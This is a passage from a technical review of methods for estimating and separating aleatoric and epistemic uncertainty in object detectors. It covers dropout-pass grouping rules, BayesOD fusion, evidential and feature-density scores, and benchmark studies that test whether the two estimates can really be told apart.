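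2. Pool the boxes and put those that overlap strongly into the same group. Many later versions also require the same class label.
3. Average the boxes in each group, and average their class probabilities.
4. Compute the spread of the box coordinates in each group and the entropy of its averaged class probabilities.
5. Reject groups whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold.

In one example image, a single pass of SSD, a fast detector of the time, returned 9 boxes. Forty-two passes returned 393 boxes in total, which the procedure sorted into 29 groups.

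The main test used 30,000 computer-rendered images of indoor scenes containing 182 kinds of object, 100 of which were absent from the detector's training. Ordinary SSD labelled unknown objects as known ones 18,331 times. With ten dropout passes and an entropy threshold that kept the balance of precision and recall the same, the number fell to 8,225. Some of that improvement needs no dropout, since ordinary SSD with an entropy threshold made 12,638 such errors at a slightly better balance of precision and recall.

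Running more passes also produces more boxes. With each version set for its best balance of precision and recall, going from 10 passes to 42 raised recall from 21% to 28%, but also raised the number of mislabelled unknown objects from about 21,000 to 32,000.

The entropy in step 4 is the total uncertainty about the class. Miller and colleagues did not compute the mutual information, which is the epistemic part of that total, although people often cite their method as a way to estimate epistemic uncertainty. The entropy could equally be high because the object is ambiguous and every pass spreads probability across the classes in the same way.

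### A car found in four of five passes

An image classifier returns one list of class probabilities on every pass, so averaging the passes is simple. A detector can return a different number of boxes on each pass. Suppose five passes run on an image in which a car is 100 pixels wide. Four passes place the car's left edge at 200, 201, 202 and 212 pixels, with the same width and height, and the fifth doesn't detect the car.

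With an IoU threshold of 0.5, the software groups all four boxes. Their average position is about 204, and the variance is 23 square pixels. With a threshold of 0.95, the box at 212 is excluded because its IoU with its nearest neighbour is only 0.82, and the variance of the remaining three is 0.7 square pixels. The epistemic estimate falls by a factor of more than 30, although the detector's output is the same. The excluded box is either discarded or passed to later stages as a second car overlapping the first.

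A strict threshold therefore limits the spread that the engineer wants to measure. Miller and colleagues knew that a threshold of 0.95 would often produce several groups per object. They preferred it because 0.8 tended to merge boxes from different objects in cluttered scenes, and because later software can join two groups more easily than it can separate a wrongly merged one.

A method that counts only successful passes ignores the fifth pass, and with it most of the disagreement, which is about whether a car exists at all. Suppose the four successful passes each gave "car" a probability of 0.8. In the fifth, the best candidate at that spot had a probability of 0.1, so the detector's score threshold removed it. Averaging over the four successful passes gives 0.8 and a mutual information of zero, since they agree perfectly. Averaging over all five gives 0.66 and a mutual information of 0.25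 bits.

Some methods in use count only the dropout passes that detect the object. In *Assessing the Uncertainty and Robustness of the Laptop Refurbishing Software*, Lu, Ali and colleagues (2024) ran 20 passes on each of six detectors that find stickers on used laptops so that a robot can remove them. They averaged over only the passes that found a given sticker, so a sticker found in 5 passes can look as certain as one found in all 20. Also reporting the fraction of passes that found the sticker would show this difference, although a fraction from only a few passes, such as four out of five, is a coarse estimate.

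Some methods drop groups that too few passes support. *LiDAR-MIMO* (2022), which merges detections from several outputs of a laser-based detector, keeps a group only if more than half of the outputs contribute to it. It cites earlier work in which this rule did better than keeping every group or requiring unanimity. A majority rule keeps the car found in four of five passes, but a unanimity rule removes it. Even a majority rule removes a pedestrian found in two of five passes, although the passes are split almost evenly on whether the pedestrian exists. The rule therefore cleans up the list of detections by deleting some of the cases with the highest epistemic uncertainty.

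### Comparing the grouping rules

Miller, Dayoub and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Merging Strategies for Sampling-based Uncertainty Techniques in Object Detection*, measured how much the grouping rule matters. They ran 20 dropout passes of SSD, trained on the 20 classes of the PASCAL VOC dataset, and grouped the same kind of output in many ways. They tested on 4,952 images from PASCAL VOC, 918 everyday photographs from COCO containing none of the 20 classes, and 2,899 underwater scenes.

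Their main measure is the uncertainty error, which is the average of the share of correct detections rejected and the share of incorrect ones accepted, at the uncertainty threshold that best separates the two. Zero is perfect, and 50% is no better than accepting every detection.

| Grouping rule | Uncertainty error, all images | Everyday photographs with unknown objects | Underwater scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
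| Ordinary SSD, one pass, no grouping | 21.6% | 23.5% | 16.2% |
| Density clustering of box corners | 19.8% | 22.7% | 12.7% |
| IoU of at least 0.95 | 18.6% | 19.5% | 10.5% |
| IoU of at least 0.95 and same label | 17.5% | 17.8% | 9.9% |

The last two columns combine errors on those images with correct detections from PASCAL VOC. With the weakest rule in the table, dropout brought almost no benefit on everyday photographs, although it needed twenty times as many passes. Everyday photographs are the more realistic test, since an unfamiliar vehicle on a street resembles the training images much more than a coral reef does. Some rules lowered mean average precision below that of ordinary SSD.

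Requiring boxes in a group to have the same label helped because it kept overlapping objects of different classes apart. Comparing the full lists of class probabilities helped little and sometimes made the results worse. Miller and colleagues suspect that dropout disturbs the exact probabilities too much for that comparison, while the winning label is more stable. Rules against grouping two boxes from the same pass did better on the familiar classes, where such boxes may well be two people standing close together.

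The study's best rule also has the weakness shown in the car example. Under strict IoU thresholds, some badly placed boxes still had low spatial spread because the boxes that differed from them were in other groups.

In *Prediction Surface Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection Models for Autonomous Driving*, Catak, Yue and Ali (2021) group boxes by position alone. They cluster the box centres with a radius of 100 pixels, so two pedestrians 60 pixels apart can end up as one object. They measure spread by drawing the smallest convex outline around each corner's positions and averaging the four areas. On driving images, larger areas were associated with lower accuracy. But adding points to an outline can enlarge it but never shrink it, so a car found in 4 of 20 passes will tend to have a smaller area than one found in all 20, and will look more certain.

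### BayesOD: fusing boxes instead of discarding them

BayesOD (Harakeh et al.) avoids matching finished boxes across passes. It builds on RetinaNet, which adjusts the same grid of anchors in every pass, so BayesOD can average the ten predictions for each anchor before thresholding or non-maximum suppression removes any of them. A pass in which the car's anchor scored only 0.1 still contributes to the average.

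For each anchor, BayesOD adds the two parts of the variance, computed over ten dropout passes. It then gathers the anchors that overlap the highest-scoring one with an IoU of at least 0.5. Instead of deleting all but the best box, BayesOD treats each box as a separate measurement of the same object and combines them, giving more weight to the more certain ones. For one coordinate and *M* anchors, the fused variance *s*<sup>2</sup> and position *m* are

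1/*s*<sup>2</sup> = Σ<sub>i</sub> 1/*s*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>

*m* = *s*<sup>2</sup> Σ<sub>i</sub> *m*<sub>i</sub>/*s*<sub>i</sub><sup>2</sup>

If one anchor puts an edge at 200 pixels with a variance of 4 and another puts it at 206 with a variance of 12, the fused position is 201.5 and the fused variance is 3.

The fused variance is smaller than either original variance, which is correct for independent measurements. But neighbouring anchors' predictions come from the same pixels and the same network. If they share an error, fusing more of them reduces the variance without improving the position estimate. The fused variance also ignores how far apart the predicted edge positions are. It would still be 3 if both anchors had placed the edge at 200. Its absolute value in square pixels may therefore be unreliable.

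The method ranked boxes well. When Harakeh and colleagues trained and tested on BDD, its uncertainty error based on box positions was 34.4%, compared with 44.2% for the next best method and 47.6% for grouping finished boxes. On COCO the figures were 30.2%, 40.4% and 45.3%, in the same order. Removing one component at a time on COCO showed where the gain came from.

| Version of BayesOD on COCO | Uncertainty error, boxes | Uncertainty error, classes |
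|---|---|---|
| Full system | 30.2% | 24.1% |
| Ordinary non-maximum suppression instead of fusion | 43.2% | 25.1% |
| Dropout spread only | 35.9% | 26.5% |
| Predicted variance only, one pass | 29.0% | 25.6% |

Fusion accounts for most of the improvement in the box figures. Dropout made them slightly worse. A single pass with the predicted variance separated good boxes from bad ones better than the full system with ten passes. Dropout helped a little with classes, however, and raised mean average precision by about one point. Harakeh and colleagues conclude that dropout may not be a good way to estimate epistemic uncertainty in detectors, and leave open whether other methods would do better. The comparison puts dropout at some disadvantage because the training and test images came from the same dataset, where epistemic uncertainty should matter least.

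### A recent implementation and its costs

Mielke's thesis applies these methods to a more modern detector, YOLOv8n, which has 3.2 million weights and is the smallest version of YOLOv8, released in 2023. He added an output for the logarithm of each coordinate's variance, which keeps the variance positive and the calculation stable. He then trained an ensemble of 20 such networks on COCO and compared it with 20 dropout passes, using an IoU threshold of 0.5 and requiring at least half of the passes to agree.

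The variance output did more harm than in *Gaussian YOLOv3*. At full weight, the Gaussian loss outweighed the detector's other training goals, so Mielke scaled it down to a tenth, but mean average precision was still lower than the standard model's. The class calculation also needed adjusting, because the entropy formula requires scores that add up to 1, while YOLOv8 gives each class a separate score between 0 and 1, with no fixed total. Mielke therefore passed the raw logits through a softmax, which discards the overall level of evidence, as in the earlier tricycle example.

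Dropout in the early and middle layers produced much less disagreement than the ensemble did. Only dropout in the detection head, at rates of 0.3 or more, came close to the ensemble's epistemic values. Mielke's explanation is that later layers smooth out random changes made in earlier ones. The dropout networks also gave higher aleatoric estimates than the ensemble did on the same images, which he attributes to their slower training. These estimates therefore do not measure a property of the images alone.

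He also degraded the test images in steps. Average uncertainty can fall as a detector gets worse, because the average leaves out the objects it misses. With the strongest random pixel noise, detections fell from 4.88 per image to 0.08. The ensemble's epistemic uncertainty about box positions rose up to the third of five noise levels and then fell. It fell because the network no longer detected the small and difficult objects, and the few large ones that remained were easier to locate, not because the network had become more certain.

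Running time depends heavily on the hardware. Mielke lists speeds for the unmodified network of about 1 millisecond per pass on a data-centre graphics processor and 80 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. Twenty passes in a row would take 20 milliseconds or 1.6 seconds, not counting the time to group boxes. In that time, a car at 50 km/h covers about 30 centimetres or 22 metres. Miller and colleagues' SSD needed 0.05 seconds per pass in 2017, or one second for 20. BayesOD with ten passes ran about four times slower than single-pass methods.

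Dropout can need less computation than an ensemble of fully separate networks. Miller and colleagues point out that everything before the first dropout layer gives the same result on every pass, so the software needs to compute it only once. The detection head, which Mielke found to be the best position for dropout, is at the end of the network, so only a small part has to be repeated. An ensemble of separate networks must run each one in full, and developers must train and store them all.

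Twenty passes of YOLOv8n take about 174 billion operations per image, enough for one pass of YOLOv8l, a larger model in the same family that needs 165 billion. YOLOv8l has a mean average precision of 52.9% on COCO, against 37.3% for YOLOv8n. With a fixed amount of computation, a designer must therefore choose between a weak detector with a measure of disagreement and a much stronger one without it. A smaller ensemble makes this trade-off less severe. Mielke cites earlier work in which five networks were enough for good results, although his own estimates stabilized only at about 15. Because repeated passes take so much computation, researchers have also tried to get the epistemic part from a single pass, for example with evidential outputs or by measuring how far an image's internal features lie from those seen in training.

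## Can one forward pass estimate both parts?

Several kinds of detector produce a separate epistemic score in a single forward pass, with little more computation than ordinary detection. Mixture density detectors use the spread among several predictions from one network. Evidential detectors predict how much evidence supports each class, and feature-density methods measure how far an object's features lie from those of objects in the training images. All three scores can help find errors, but it is much less certain that they measure a lack of knowledge.

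### Several predictions from one network

Choi, Elezi and colleagues (2021), in *Active Learning for Deep Object Detection via Probabilistic Modeling*, built a detector that outputs four bell curves for each box coordinate instead of one. Each curve *k* has a mean μ<sub>k</sub>, a variance σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup> and a weight π<sub>k</sub>, and the weights add up to 1. The two parts are then

aleatoric = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> σ<sub>k</sub><sup>2</sup>

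epistemic = Σ<sub>k</sub> π<sub>k</sub> (μ<sub>k</sub> − μ̄)<sup>2</sup>

where μ̄ is the weighted average of the means. This is the variance formula for ensembles, with curves in place of models. With only one curve, the epistemic part is always zero. For classes, each component gives its own set of probabilities, and the spread among these sets is the epistemic part.

Choi and colleagues used the scores to choose which images people should label next. They trained SSD on 2,000 images, then twice added the 1,000 images with the highest scores. Mean average precision reached 69.4%, compared with 68.5% for images chosen at random. Twenty-five dropout passes and an ensemble of three networks reached 69.4% and 69.3%, but took 0.689 and 0.093 seconds per image, while Choi's method took 0.031.

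The aleatoric and epistemic scores selected different images, with an overlap of 48% for boxes and 33% for classes. But if the aleatoric scores measured only irreducible noise, the images selected with them should have been poor training material. After the first addition of images, training on those selected by either aleatoric score gave a precision of 67.1%, compared with 66.8% and 66.5% for the two epistemic scores. After the second, the epistemic scores were ahead by about 0.2 points, which is within the variation between training runs. The aleatoric scores therefore probably also reflected things the detector could still learn.

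The epistemic formula has a more basic problem. Training fits the curves jointly to describe how the true positions vary, so they are not rival models of the world. Suppose a hedge hides the rear of a car, and the rear edge lay at 200 pixels in half the training images of such scenes and at 220 in the other half. A well-trained network can put one curve at each position. If each curve has a variance of 4, the aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part is 100. A million more photographs of cars behind hedges would leave both numbers the same. With a single curve, the full 104 would count as aleatoric.

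### Evidence for each class

Evidential learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced for image classifiers in 2018, keeps the overall level of evidence that a softmax discards. The network turns each logit into an amount of evidence *e*<sub>k</sub> that cannot be negative, often with the softplus function, log(1 + exp(*l*<sub>k</sub>)). For *K* classes,

α<sub>k</sub> = *e*<sub>k</sub> + 1

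*S* = Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub>

*p*<sub>k</sub> = α<sub>k</sub> / *S*

*u* = *K* / *S*

The numbers α<sub>k</sub> define a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over sets of class probabilities. It narrows as *S* grows. The class probabilities *p*<sub>k</sub> are its mean, and *u* serves as the epistemic score.

| Evidence for car, truck, bicycle | Probability of "car" | *u* |
|---|---|---|
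| 27, 0, 0 | 0.93 | 0.1 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 0.33 | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.33 | 1 |

The second row represents an ambiguous but familiar object, and the third an unfamiliar one. An ordinary detector could give both the same scores. Softplus evidence also distinguishes the motorised tricycle's two sets of logits, which had the same softmax scores. Logits of 4, 1 and 1 give a "car" probability of 0.52 and a *u* of 0.31. Lowering each logit by 10 changes these to 0.33 and almost 1.

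This helps only if the network produces little evidence for a tricycle. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the basic Dirichlet model has no built-in way to recognise inputs far from the training data. A related method, the prior network, learns to produce little evidence for unfamiliar inputs by training on examples of them, but developers must find suitable examples in advance.

Park et al. (2023), in *Active Learning for Object Detection with Evidential Deep Learning*, brought the method to detectors by adding a "model evidence head", a branch beside the ones for classes and boxes. It supports an epistemic score for each box. Like Choi and colleagues, they wanted to choose images for labelling, so they needed one score per image. They sorted the boxes into levels by their attributes and combined the scores from the bottom level up, which kept an image from scoring highly merely because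 many boxes covered the same object.

*Ev-YOLO* (Barbarit--Gaboriau, Laghmara and colleagues, 2026) extends the evidence formulas to box edges. For each edge, it predicts evidence for each of YOLOv8's 16 position bins and computes *u* as 16/*S*. For classes, it predicts evidence for and against each class separately.

On the KITTI driving dataset, *u* for location was higher for a wrong detection than for a correct one in 93% of comparisons, versus 79% for the entropy of ordinary YOLOv8's bins. Mean average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 91.0% to 86.3%.

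The entropy of Ev-YOLO's bins did slightly better than *u*, at 94%, although entropy measures total uncertainty. The experiment therefore supports *u* as an error warning more than as a measure of the epistemic part. The score also rose steadily when Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues added random noise to the images. Noise destroys information, which is an aleatoric effect, but also makes the images unlike the training set, so either effect could explain the rise. The researchers list separating the two parts of location uncertainty as future work.

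### Does the evidence depend on the data?

If *u* is epistemic, it should fall as the training set grows. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues tested this in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024). They trained an ordinary network on each of 100 freshly drawn versions of an artificial dataset and used the spread of its predicted probabilities as a reference. An evidential network trained on one version should produce a similar spread, but it did not with 100, 500 or 1,000 training examples. The mismatch was especially large for inputs outside the range of the training data.

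Their mathematical analysis explains why. Some evidential losses depend only on the average class probabilities. Dirichlet distributions with α of (2, 1, 1) and (200, 100, 100) have the same average, so such a loss is the same for both, although the second represents a hundred times as much evidence. Other losses, including the main term of Ev-YOLO's, keep rewarding narrower distributions. Without another term, the best solution is a distribution concentrated at a single point, which has no epistemic uncertainty however small the dataset.

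Developers prevent this collapse with a regulariser, a loss term that penalises large amounts of evidence. Jürgens and colleagues show that the regulariser's strength, λ, effectively sets an "uncertainty budget" for the training examples as a whole. The size of the epistemic score therefore partly depends on the developer's choice of λ.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what a widely used family of these losses converges to with unlimited data. If η<sub>k</sub> is the true probability of class *k* for a given input, then

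α<sub>k</sub> → 1 + η<sub>k</sub> / λ

so *S* approaches *K* + 1/λ. With three classes and λ = 0.01, *S* approaches 103 and *u* approaches 0.03. With λ = 0.1, *u* approaches 0.23. The number of training images does not appear in the formula. In Shen and colleagues' experiments with image classifiers, accuracy rose as they added data while the epistemic score stayed almost constant. The aleatoric score changed with λ, although the ambiguity of the images had not.

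The scores can still be used to flag unfamiliar inputs, and neither paper says they are useless. Flagging only requires ranking strange objects above familiar ones, which a score can do even if its size has no meaning. But a team deciding whether to collect another 100,000 images has to know how much of the uncertainty those images would remove, and a ranking is not enough for that.

### Replies and repairs

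In *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) accept that *u* does not shrink to zero with more data, but say it measures "distributional" uncertainty, the spread of plausible class probabilities for one input according to one trained network. They reserve "epistemic" for uncertainty about the network's weights, which an evidential network leaves out because it uses a single set of weights. This makes the theory consistent, but they can no longer claim that one pass estimates the uncertainty that more data would reduce.

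*An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), a paper on predicting clicks in search results, defends evidential learning as a heuristic. It accepts that the loss does not lead to the right spread, but argues that in practice a regulariser and early stopping can keep the distribution wide enough to be a useful proxy.

Most of the repairs address other faults. Liu and colleagues describe R-EDL, which lets developers tune the constant *K* in the formula for *u*, and I-EDL, which limits excessive evidence. A third variant, RED, handles examples for which the network produces no evidence. *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) shows that the training signal vanishes for such examples. With softplus, the evidence at a logit of −9 changes by only about 0.0001 for each unit change in the logit, so the network would learn almost nothing from a labelled tricycle with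 that logit. Fixing this helps the network learn from unfamiliar objects, but it doesn't make *u* depend on how many images the network was trained on.

Shen and colleagues' own fix addresses that dependence. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its epistemic score fell as the dataset grew, and it was among the best methods at detecting unfamiliar images. It needs only one pass in use, but developers must first train the ensemble from which it learns how much predictions disagree.

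### GMM-Det: distance from familiar objects

Feature-density methods record which internal values the network produces for familiar objects, and treat a new object as unfamiliar if its values are far from all of them. They don't need several curves or a distribution over probabilities. GMM-Det, which Miller and colleagues proposed in their 2021 paper on unknown objects, uses the logits as these values.

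The first step is to make the logits of each class cluster around a fixed centre during training. This centre has a positive value *a* for the class's own logit and −*a* for all the others. An extra loss term, the anchor loss, is the distance between an object's logits and the centre of its true class.

After training, the developers collect the logits of correct detections and fit a Gaussian mixture model to each class. This is again a weighted sum of bell curves, but here it describes where a whole class lies rather than where one edge might be. Miller and colleagues used five or six curves per class. They found that a single round curve worked much worse, since cars seen from the front and from the side can form separate clusters.

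For a new detection with logits *l*, the software computes the log density under each class's mixture. If the highest of these values is below a threshold, the software rejects the detection as unfamiliar. With *a* = 5 and the classes car, truck and bicycle, the centre for cars is (5, −5, −5), and the tricycle's logits of (4, 1, 1) are 8.5 units away. If most cars in training lay within 3 units of the centre, the tricycle would have a very low density despite its high softmax score.

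The calculation added 3.5 milliseconds per image to Faster R-CNN and 6.7 to RetinaNet. On RetinaNet, an ensemble of five models added 173 milliseconds and BayesOD added 313.

Miller and colleagues interpret low density as epistemic uncertainty. But they fit the mixtures only to correct detections with a confidence of at least 0.7, which excludes most ambiguous ones. A familiar pedestrian in thick fog, with middling logits for both "person" and "signpost", would also lie far from every cluster. Low density indicates that a detection is unlike the clear, correct ones, which can happen because the object is unfamiliar or the image is poor.

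### Kumar and colleagues' two scores

In *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features*, Kumar, Poggi and colleagues (2025) try to estimate both parts from a network's features without changing the network. For each detected object, they take a vector *v* of 256 features and compare it with the vectors for a set of reference detections.

The aleatoric score is based on the Mahalanobis distance from the average *m* of those reference lists:

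*M* = √((*v* − *m*)<sup>T</sup> *C*<sup>−1</sup> (*v* − *m*))

*C* is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features usually vary, both individually and together. The formula measures distance in units of that usual variation. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a deviation of 5 contributes a distance of 5 in the first and only 0.5 in the second. Kumar and colleagues take the logarithm of *M* and rescale it to run from 0 to 1.

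The epistemic score is a weighted sum of three statistics, each also scaled from 0 to 1:

- Support deficiency is meant to be high when few reference objects lie nearby. Each of the 100 nearest neighbours exerts a "force" on the new object, and the score is the size of the total.
- Geometric collapse is high when the 50 nearest neighbours vary in only a few directions. The formula is 1 − (*r* − 1)/(*d* − 1), where *r* is the effective number of directions and *d* is the number of features.
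- Layer inconsistency is high when the object's features change direction sharply from one of four chosen network layers to the next.

Computing the aleatoric and epistemic scores takes less than a millisecond per detection. Over 21,324 detections from MOT17, a set of pedestrian videos, the correlation between the two scores was 0.048, where 0 means no linear relation.

Kumar and colleagues then used the scores to choose between five sizes of YOLOv8 for each video frame. They reasoned that a larger model can help with an unfamiliar view but not with a blurred one, so the software should switch to a larger one when the epistemic score is high and the aleatoric score is low. A controller trained by trial and error on this principle used 58.2% fewer active network weights than the largest model alone, and the average IoU differed by 0.4%. A controller given a single total uncertainty score used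 44.6% fewer.

### How strong is the evidence for a separation?

The low correlation is weak evidence, because Kumar and colleagues chose the weights of the three epistemic statistics partly to reduce it. Tuning lowered the average absolute correlation across 24 combinations of detector and dataset from 0.23 with equal weights to 0.047. The paper's text gives 0.082 as the largest value for any combination, but its main results table lists values up to 0.197.

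Correct estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty can be correlated. If night scenes are both dark and rare in the training data, both estimates should be higher for those scenes. Low correlation also doesn't show that the epistemic score is correct, because random numbers would have almost no correlation with the aleatoric score either. Showing that the epistemic score measures the model's ignorance requires separate evidence.

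As detection quality got worse, the aleatoric score rose clearly while the epistemic score stayed nearly flat. Kumar and colleagues take this as confirmation that the scores are independent, but an uninformative epistemic score would also stay flat. More encouragingly, the average epistemic score on MOT17 fell from 0.57 for the smallest YOLOv8 to 0.24 for the largest, as one would expect if larger models represent more. However, the weighting of the score's components also changed between models. Layer inconsistency made up 78% of the score for the smallest model and 34% for the largest, so the averages are not on a common scale.

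The formula for support deficiency also seems to work against its purpose. A neighbour at distance *D* exerts a force of about exp(−*D*)/*D*<sup>2</sup>, which is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0000005 at a distance of 10. An object far from the whole reference set would therefore be subject to almost no force and get a low score, unless the rescaling step reverses the order.

Conversely, the aleatoric score may respond to unfamiliar objects. GMM-Det treats distance from familiar examples as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, while Kumar and colleagues treat a similar distance as aleatoric. GMM-Det measures density around each class in the logits, and Kumar and colleagues measure distance from one overall average in earlier features, but a sharp photograph of a tricycle could be far from the familiar examples on both measures. Kumar and colleagues' software would then treat the photograph as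 degraded and might not switch to a larger model.

Their experiments could hardly have revealed this, because all three datasets show pedestrians or dancers. They also split each video in half to get reference and test detections, so the test contained no new classes and little change of scene. In those conditions, a detection far from the average is probably blurred or partly hidden. The score's correlation of about −0.5 with IoU on MOT17 shows that it finds poor boxes.

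The saving from model selection is better evidence than the correlation, because it shows that two scores were more useful to the controller than one total. But two scores can carry more information than their total even if they don't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. A more direct test would run the smallest and largest models on every frame. If the scores are labelled correctly, the larger model should correct many of the errors with high epistemic scores and few of those with high aleatoric scores.

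## Do the two estimates measure different things?

Running a small and a large model on the same frames would test one use of Kumar and colleagues' scores. A more general test is to deliberately change one source of uncertainty and see which estimate changes. Researchers have done this mostly with image classifiers, and more recently with tabular data and medical images. The estimate meant to measure that source usually changes, but the other often does too. Hardly anyone has run the full test on a detector.

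### What a valid separation predicts

| Change | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More sensor noise or label ambiguity | Rises | Stays about the same |
| Less training data | Stays about the same | Rises |

Kendall and Gal's experiment with smaller training sets covered only the bottom row. In *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024) argue that a test needs all four cells. Many evaluations check only that each estimate rises when it should. A system that reported total uncertainty as both estimates would pass such a check, because the total rises in both rows.

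De Jong and colleagues score a method by varying the label noise or the amount of data and correlating each estimate with the classifier's error rate. The correlation should be 1 in the "rises" cells and 0 in the others. Their disentanglement error is the average distance of the four correlations from these ideal values, so a perfect separation scores 0. A method that reported the total uncertainty as both estimates would score (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5.

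The table entry is "about the same" because noise makes learning harder, so it should raise epistemic uncertainty a little. Suppose a model estimates the average position of a box edge from 100 labels whose noise has a variance of 9 square pixels. The epistemic uncertainty about the average is then 9/100 = 0.09 square pixels. If the noise variance rises to 36, the epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.36. The epistemic part has grown by only 0.27 square pixels while the aleatoric part has grown by 27, but both have quadrupled.

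Measures based on correlations or percentages can therefore give poor scores to correct estimates. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026), a paper on classification, divides the percentage rise in the epistemic estimate by the percentage rise in the aleatoric one, and treats a ratio of 1 as full entanglement. The box edge above would have a ratio of 1, so it would count as fully entangled.

### Running the test on a detector

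Researchers could adapt de Jong and colleagues' two experiments to a detector as follows.

1. Set aside a fixed set of labelled test images.
2. Train the detector on 1%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the remaining images. Train for more rounds on the smaller sets, so that the networks don't simply stop too early.
3. Train it again on all the images, but shift the labelled box edges at random and swap some of the class labels. Increase the noise in steps.
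4. Record both estimates for every labelled object in the test images, and compare the changes with the table.

If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 5 pixels, the aleatoric variance of an edge should rise by about 25 square pixels.

Pixel noise must be in both the training and the test images, because noise in the test images alone could rightly raise both estimates. The set of objects must also stay fixed, because average uncertainty can fall misleadingly when objects go undetected, as Mielke saw. Barbarit--Gaboriau and colleagues avoided that problem in their noise test by measuring location uncertainty at the hand-drawn boxes, but they added noise only to the evaluation images.

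These experiments compare averages over a dataset, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that good averages don't guarantee a correct split for each image. *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026) describes a finer test on clothing pictures. In one run, the researchers gave all the trousers random labels and removed all the bags from the training data. The two estimates were correlated, but together they still distinguished the randomly labelled group from the missing one. A similar test for detectors could scramble the boxes around cyclists and leave tricycles out of the training data.

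### High correlations on ImageNet

The best-known evidence of overlap comes from image classification. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested 19 methods on CIFAR-10, which has small photographs in ten classes, and 18 of them on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of class probabilities that the entropy formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic parts. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two parts was 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means that both rank the images identically. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

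Some correlation between the two estimates is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are rarer in ImageNet, so the networks have seen fewer of them. Mucsányi and colleagues used disagreement among human annotators as the true aleatoric uncertainty, and estimated that this effect accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45.

They got a much lower correlation, 0.15, by pairing two unrelated methods, the entropy of an ordinary network and a Mahalanobis distance. The Mahalanobis distance was the best of all the methods at telling corrupted images from clean ones and had almost no relation to annotator disagreement. However, its developers' procedure includes training on corrupted images, and its lead disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger than in training. Corruption is also a debatable test of epistemic uncertainty, because it can raise aleatoric uncertainty too.

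In *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) draw on studies comparing the two estimates to argue that uncertainty cannot be split exactly into aleatoric and epistemic parts. They report that aleatoric estimates work about as well as epistemic ones for detecting unfamiliar images, and that epistemic estimates work about as well as aleatoric ones for predicting annotator disagreement.

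### When correlation is not a fault

De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong measure, since even correct estimates must be correlated when unfamiliar images also tend to be ambiguous, as rare, dark night scenes do. They still found substantial overlap in their own experiments. On CIFAR-10, the entropy formula had a disentanglement error of 0.295 with dropout and 0.415 with an ensemble of ten networks. A variance-based alternative for classifiers had average errors between 0.51 and 0.73 across two image datasets, a set of wine measurements and a set of brain signals. This is no better than using the total uncertainty for both estimates.

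The results for an ensemble trained on ImageNet show where the two estimates fail to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. Each number is the distance from the ideal correlation, so 0 is best.

| Change | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More label noise | 0.001 | 0.015 |
| Less training data | 0.947 | 0.026 |

The epistemic estimate passed both tests. The aleatoric estimate tracked label noise almost perfectly but also changed with the amount of data. On CIFAR-10 it usually rose as the training set grew, perhaps because networks that have memorised a few images are too confident in each prediction. If this happened in a detector, a team might wrongly conclude that its new photographs were noisier than the old ones.

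### Tests with a known answer

Because Wizgall and colleagues generated the outcomes in their datasets, they could compare each estimate with a true value. They varied the kinds of relationship, noise and gaps in the data across 13 datasets, which gave 312 tasks. Each task is to predict a single number from tabular data, which is closer to predicting a box edge than to choosing a class, but none of the tasks involve images.

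Across the 17 methods, the estimates' rank correlation with the true value ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty. The two best methods use Gaussian processes, statistical models whose uncertainty grows as inputs get farther from the training examples.

The true aleatoric uncertainty and the true spread of plausible answers had an average correlation of 0.42. The two estimates from an ordinary ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more strongly coupled than the true quantities, while those from an evidential network had a correlation of 0.57. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than earlier work suggested, at least if epistemic uncertainty means only the spread. When they also counted the error shared by all the models as epistemic, most methods looked more entangled.

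They also checked whether detecting unfamiliar inputs is a fair test of an epistemic estimate, as many studies assume. They trained the methods on white wines and used the epistemic estimates to pick out red ones. The methods' ranking on this task, measured on all the wines, closely matched their ranking against the known truth.

But most red wines are chemically far from white ones, which makes them easy to pick out. Among red and white wines at similar distances from the training data, the two rankings no longer agreed, and ensembles now did best. One of the two Gaussian-process methods that had followed the truth most closely picked the red wine in only 55% of red-white pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. A detector's success with one kind of strange object is therefore weak evidence that its epistemic estimate is right in general.

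### Nineteen combinations on medical images

Segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel, is closer to detection because it also locates things. In *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*, Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) paired four ways of modelling ambiguity with five ways of handling epistemic uncertainty, which gave 19 workable combinations. They trained each combination on lung scans, scans of throat tumours and photographs of the retina. Four or five doctors had outlined the relevant region in every image.

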